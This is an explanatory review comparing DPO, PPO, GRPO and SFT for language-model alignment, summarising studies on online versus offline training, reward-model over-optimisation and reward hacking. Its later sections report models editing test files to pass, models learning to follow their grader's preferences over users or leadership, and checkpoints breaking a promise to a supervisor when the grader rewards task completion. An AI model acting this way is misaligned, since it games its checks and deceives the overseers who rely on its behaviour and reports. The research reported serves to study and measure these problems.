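Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed that tuning can determine whether PPO improves a model or makes it worse. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted the introductory problems it solved within five attempts. The SFT model solved 38.6%. A basic version of PPO, with 64 answers per batch, reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

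They then compared the tuned PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new answers. The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and both code tests used the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
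| Safety, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, harder problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's clearest lead is on code, but its reward there came from running test cases, so those results do not measure the value of a learned reward model. DPO's score of zero is also not typical of the method. The model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset and began writing meaningless fragments.

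In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap. They applied both methods to the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, using the same labelled comparisons, on each of five datasets. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks in six categories was higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

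The safety gain came almost entirely from one dataset, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. After training on those votes, the DPO model scored 67.3 for safety and the PPO model scored 79.4. For each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

The choice of data mattered more than the method. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, though its score on school mathematics rose by five points.

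In both studies, PPO learned from fresh answers while ordinary DPO learned from stored ones, so PPO's lead could come from the fresh answers, the extra networks or both.

### Keeping the scorer and changing the freshness

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of freshness more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights. In the offline version, it never received them. A program scored the mathematics answers, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored answers to ordinary chat requests. Both scorers stayed the same throughout, including for offline DPO.

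The last two columns are scores on two tests of open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Training | Model that writes the answers | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Refreshed every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
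| GRPO | Refreshed every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO raised scores by 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval without adding a network. When DPO and GRPO were both online, neither was clearly better. DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, and they were almost equal in mathematics.

In mathematics, the model that generated the answers didn't have to be refreshed after every update. Refreshing it every 100 updates gave an equally good score of 58.9. On chat requests, the same interval made training unstable.

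*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods in one codebase on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SFT had an advantage over DPO because it trained on the dataset's worked solutions, while DPO trained on pairs of the model's own answers.

At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, went from last place among the working offline methods to first, with 85.8%. Li attributes this reversal to model size, but much of it seems to come from answer format, because the main score counts only answers written in the expected form. With more lenient answer extraction, SFT gains 3.9 points and SimPO loses 4.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Li did not run GRPO at this size.

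Li also tested 20 variants of the DPO loss, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with a lead of about four points.

### Why should a reward model help at all?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model cannot add information about people's preferences, and may lose some, because the model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. The policy's new answers add none either, because the reward model labels them. The researchers also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

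The version with a reward model did better in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia, a family of small open models. Policies and reward models started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons, and both versions used the DPO loss with the same settings. In the online version, which used the reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever fraction of the human comparisons the researchers used. Both versions took the same number of training steps, but sampling 25 summaries per post took extra compute.

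Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Follow offline DPO with either a second pass or an online round | The online round helped more |
| Errors by the GPT-4o judge | Measure the training objective directly | Online training still did better |
| Extra examples make the optimum easier to find | Add prompts until there are nearly three times as many | Almost no further gain |
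| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train on comparisons of one model's answers only | An online round after DPO still helped |

They instead favour the explanation that judging an answer can be easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that do well under a simple rule, while DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons without following any simple rule.

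Two findings support the explanation that online training does better because judging a summary is easier than writing one. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. Second, the advantage of online training shrank or disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in difficulty. When they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the online round added only about one point. They also scored ordinary summaries by their overlap in wording with a reference summary. Judging is then no easier than writing, because a judge must know the reference to apply the score, and a writer who knows the reference can copy it. With this score, the online round added nothing.

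### Can a policy judge what it can't write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Under DPO, the policy is also a reward model. If learning to write is the hard part, we would expect a policy that can't write good answers to be a poor judge of them too.

One experiment used a puzzle in which the answer is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. A one-billion-parameter policy trained to judge routes picked the correct one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a standard reward model, but the policy never wrote a correct route itself.

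DPO scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, not by how probable it is. If training raises the probability of every correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged, the correct answers all score higher than the wrong ones, but the model still almost never writes them.

Standard reward models are often more accurate on real preference data than models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Razin and colleagues attribute this to DPO's greater sensitivity to wording. A standard reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. DPO's score depends on the particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase and can even lower it. In tests with six models, the standard reward models were more accurate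 on paraphrased and translated answers, while the DPO models were as accurate or more accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The objection is a strong explanation of why reward models judge better, but writing is still difficult. In the route experiment, the policy was excellent at judging routes but never produced a correct one. Online training wouldn't have helped it much, since a judge would have had no correct route to reward.

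Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reach a more conditional answer. They drop the assumption that both models can represent the ideal solution and still allow unlimited data:

| | Policy can represent the ideal | Policy is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true preferences** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF is as good or better |
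| **Reward model is too limited** | DPO is as good or better | Either can win |

Small tests with GPT-2 Large are consistent with this table. RLHF performed better than DPO when the reward model was perfect and the lower half of the policy was frozen, but worse when the reward model was weak and the whole policy was trained.

A reward model can also need fewer comparisons than DPO if preferences depend on only a few features. In Shi and colleagues' simplified setting, the reward model's error is proportional to k log d / n and DPO's to d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and k the number that matter. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k log d is about 1,700, so DPO would need roughly 2.4 times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The reward model's formula also assumes a training method that looks for a small set of relevant features, which ordinary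 reward-model training doesn't do.

### Fresh answers or a second network?

Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of summaries from the SFT model, then trained a reward model on those labels. When this reward model labelled more summaries from the same SFT model, training on them did about as well as offline DPO on the original labels. Training did better when the reward model labelled summaries from the policy that DPO had already improved.

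In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, answers newly generated by the policy helped even without a learned reward model. So most of the advantage seems to come from judging the policy's current answers, which requires a reward model or some other judge when requests are open-ended.

Xu and colleagues' safety experiments show that the stored answers in a preference dataset can be a poor match for the policy being trained. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, only 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. First running SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the same general-instruction model, without the extra SFT.

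A critic is a separate matter, because its usual job is to make the updates less noisy, not to judge new answers.

### What happens to the alignment a model already has?

Developers often train an aligned model further on a particular task. A method can do well on the task and still change how the model refuses harmful requests or handles facts. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on mathematics and on programming, using either SFT or GRPO with a program as the judge, and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, refusals and power-seeking.

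| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Results that clearly changed, out of 60 | 18 | 3 |
| Results that stayed essentially the same | 32 | 47 |

The remaining results were too uncertain to classify. SFT improved 28 of 60 scores, worsened 30 and left two unchanged, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. GRPO made Llama 3.1 8B better at refusing jailbreaks but more likely to invent facts.

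In one model trained on mathematics with SFT, the score for following instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint tested and 11.8 points by the end, so stopping training sooner would have prevented only part of the loss.

Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced the changes. On two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 as β rose to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty also undoes some of the improvements and needs a reference model, so plain SFT uses one fewer network but produces larger changes.

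These results don't show that the next-token loss itself causes the drift, because SFT trained on solutions from a dataset, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers and had a KL penalty. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would be a better test, because it applies the next-token loss to the model's own correct answers, but the study did not include it.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended requests

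For mathematics and code, a program can check new answers directly, so the case against a separate reward model is fairly strong. Online training outperforms offline training on these tasks, and the differences between online losses are often small. The gains can be narrow. In Li's experiments, five methods differed by 19.3 points on the school mathematics used for training, but by only 0.54 points on harder competition problems. The evidence on alignment drift comes only from training on mathematics and programming.

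For open-ended requests, fresh answers seem to help even more, but they need a judge, and the results are less certain because another language model usually does the final scoring. Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model scored long answers higher, and their chat models learned to write them. The researchers chose the final models by a length-corrected score, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

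Success in mathematics doesn't reliably carry over to chat, or the reverse. Training with online DPO on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score only from 27.8 to 34.9, and training on chat requests alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The feedback-conditional policy's tie with GRPO in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle a request for advice. For open-ended writing, the closest comparison between an online next-token method and PPO is on Reddit summaries, where ALT tied with PPO, but the conditions were not matched.

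## Does removing the reward model prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Padding an answer for a reward model that favours length, like the one Lanchantin and colleagues used, is a mild case, and a coding agent editing the tests it is supposed to pass is a more serious one. The score often comes from a reward model, but DPO, which trains without one, still has the problem. The evidence for next-token methods is mostly indirect, but it suggests they do too.

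### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised for too long against an imperfect score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

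They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Under both, the small reward model's score kept going up, while the true quality rose, levelled off and then fell. This later decline is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain is approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

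PPO: d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β the decline. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the best of 16 answers gives a true gain of 0.99, the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result at 60,000.

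Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked at a higher level and at a greater divergence. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent this, only stopped the policy from moving as far, as ending the run early would have. It did not raise the quality reached at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

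For quality to fall, the reward model must be consistently wrong about unusual answers. Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline, because even if half of the variation in scores is noise, half of any gain in score is real and quality still rises. If longer answers were always better in the pairs the reward model learned from, for example, it may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where readers benefit.

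Best-of-n sampling can over-optimise a reward model without changing the policy's parameters, so over-optimisation doesn't require reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects answers the same way, so SFT trains on text that already reflects the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues did not test methods that condition on a label. They list GeDi-style steering and Decision Transformers, both related to control tokens, as future work.

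### A limit on what any method can learn from comparisons

The 2022 experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter judge, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with the logarithm itself fitted about as well, but much faster growth clearly did not. The optimisation was done by selecting or reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

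They also prove an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that training allows, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ, so 500 times as much feedback raises the limit by 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy drift further doesn't raise the limit.

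The proof doesn't depend on how a method uses the comparisons, so the limit applies to DPO and Chain of Hindsight as much as to a reward model. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, but a real network learns from similar answers. And a limit on the gain doesn't imply that quality will fall when someone tries to exceed it.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

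There is direct evidence of a fall in quality with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

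With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO was the least affected of the three losses. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the curves well, even though training used no reward model. The win rates are based on GPT-4's ratings of the summaries, which are also imperfect and may differ from a reader's.

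Length was only part of the problem. Correcting for it changed how much quality the 2.8-billion-parameter model gained for a given divergence, but did not remove the decline.

DPO can over-fit a fixed set of preferences because its loss, as the earlier derivation showed, depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. Assume that the reference model finds all three equally likely:

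| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | DPO loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |

All three policies are optimal, although policy C nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. In real data, unseen answers vastly outnumber compared ones. When the researchers trained a small network on a single pair of sequences, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. A reward model would score such answers, though it may score them wrongly, while offline DPO has no way to evaluate them.

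The next-token loss doesn't have this particular gap. If the first and second answers appear equally often in the training text, the loss is lowest only under policy A. A next-token method therefore has less freedom to drift towards text that no judge has seen, but it learns whatever the judge selected or labelled, including the mistakes.

### When a model trains on its own praised answers

Consider a judge who can't always tell whether an answer is true and is impressed by confidence. In this made-up example, the judge praises 60% of correct answers, 90% of wrong answers that sound confident, and 20% of wrong answers that sound hesitant. After each round, the model trains on its praised answers with the next-token loss, and then writes new ones. The first three columns after the round number show what share of its answers is of each kind:

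| Rounds | Correct | Confident but wrong | Hesitant and wrong | Overall chance of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 66% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 88% |

Praise increases in every round, while accuracy rises for two rounds and then collapses. Gao and colleagues found the same curve with a reward model, but here it appears without a reward model or reinforcement learning. At first, the judge correctly rejects the obvious failures. After that, the remaining answers differ mainly in the respect the judge gets wrong.

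*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves the general result behind the last column. When a model repeatedly retrains on outputs that a curator has picked, the curator's expected reward rises and the variation in that reward disappears. Accuracy improves only as far as the curator rewards it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies the same loop when an attacker corrupts some of the preference data in every round. The feedback-conditional policy is a real example of a runaway next-token loop, because its answers kept getting shorter when the prompts asked for concise ones.

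Offline methods are safer in this respect because they run the loop only once. One round can move the model by a KL divergence of at most log(1 / chance of praise), or 0.76 in the example, which is slightly less than the divergence from keeping the best of five answers. This protection comes from optimising less, so it also limits how much the model improves. It doesn't address the separate risk that a user asks a labelled model for bad text.

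### Models that learn to follow their grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model might learn it as a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the source of its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it has learned about the preferences of its grader (whatever scores its answers). Such a model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so watching it under ordinary conditions doesn't reveal the tendency.

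The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model gives the grader's preference more weight than the leadership's. For other pairs of copies, the documents made the grader's preference conflict with users' preferences or with a fictional EU law.

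They applied this test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, though the growth was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

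| Documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the first row. It became honest mainly when the documents said that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% result might think the model was honest.

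A policy can also hack a program that checks answers, so this experiment doesn't show that reward models in particular are to blame. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two open models on programming tasks, with unit tests as the source of reward. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the documents said that the grader preferred it. With this training, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards the hack can therefore make a policy follow its grader more generally.

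### Is there similar evidence for next-token methods?

None of the studies of next-token methods in the earlier sections includes a comparable measurement, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from a model that Højmark and colleagues built to check their test. They had gpt-oss-120b act on behalf of its grader, kept the attempts that did what the grader preferred, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be the model's own goal, and ran SFT on the result. The finished model followed the grader strongly. This shows that the next-token loss can teach reward-seeking from examples that demonstrate it, but not that ordinary next-token training produces it without such examples, as the o3 run appears to have done.

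We have reason to expect offline and online methods to differ. SFT on human-written answers gives a model little opportunity to learn what its judge prefers. But when a judge repeatedly selects from the model's own answers, those in which the model works out the judge's preferences will tend to be praised and added to the training text. The feedback-conditional policy goes further, since its prompt states the reaction wanted from the judge. Running the same test on successive checkpoints of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning, with the same judge, would help to settle the question. Even for reinforcement learning, the evidence that this habit grows during training comes from a single run.

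### The case for keeping a reward model

A reward model is a separate network, so developers can examine it before they rely on it. They can use it to score any answer, read the answers it ranks highest, and test it on new human comparisons. DPO's implicit scores are much less useful for this. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, how accurately those scores ranked pairs of answers had no visible relation to the policy's quality among models of the same size. The training loss was no better a guide, so developers could not use either measure to decide when to stop training.

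Developers can test a classifier that labels pretraining text too. But once the model has learned from the labels, correcting a mistake means relabelling the text and training on it again. Developers can correct a reward model while training is under way. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that training covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same from stage to stage, the true gain increases by

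β × d × log k

According to their fitted curve, four stages would add twice as much as two if new comparisons were collected at every stage. They did not test this prediction.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) tries to avoid that expense by updating the reward model during training with the policy's own answers and no new human labels. The method adds a small output layer to the reward model that predicts the average score for a prompt. The policy then writes 16 answers to the prompt. Answers that score well above the prediction become good examples, those that score well below it become bad examples, and the method drops the rest. The reward model trains on these examples and scores the answers again before the policy learns from them.

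The prediction matters because simpler rules can damage a reward model. In one case, two correct answers to a question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72. A rule that pairs the highest and lowest scores would have trained the reward model to treat the first as worse. Under the new method, both counted as good because they scored above the predicted 5.38. Replacing the learned prediction with the actual average of the 16 scores lowered the reward model's accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 68.6%.

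The full method raised that accuracy to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% for further training on stored comparisons. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter policy's results, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The AlpacaEval results are corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| GRPO with a fixed reward model | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with the reward model updated during the run | 53.3% | 33.5% |
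| A new GRPO run with the improved reward model | 54.2% | 33.9% |

GRPO with the fixed reward model scored lower than SFT on Arena-Hard, which could be mild over-optimisation or noise. Updating the reward model raised peak memory from 50 to 62 GB and training time from 26 to 29 hours. The best scores in the table also required a second run.

These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues tested only policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The method can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because it uses that model's own scores to choose which answers count as good. If the reward model consistently overrates long answers, it will sort them into the good examples and learn to overrate them further. Correcting such an error takes evidence that doesn't come from the reward model, such as new human comparisons or a program that can check the answers.
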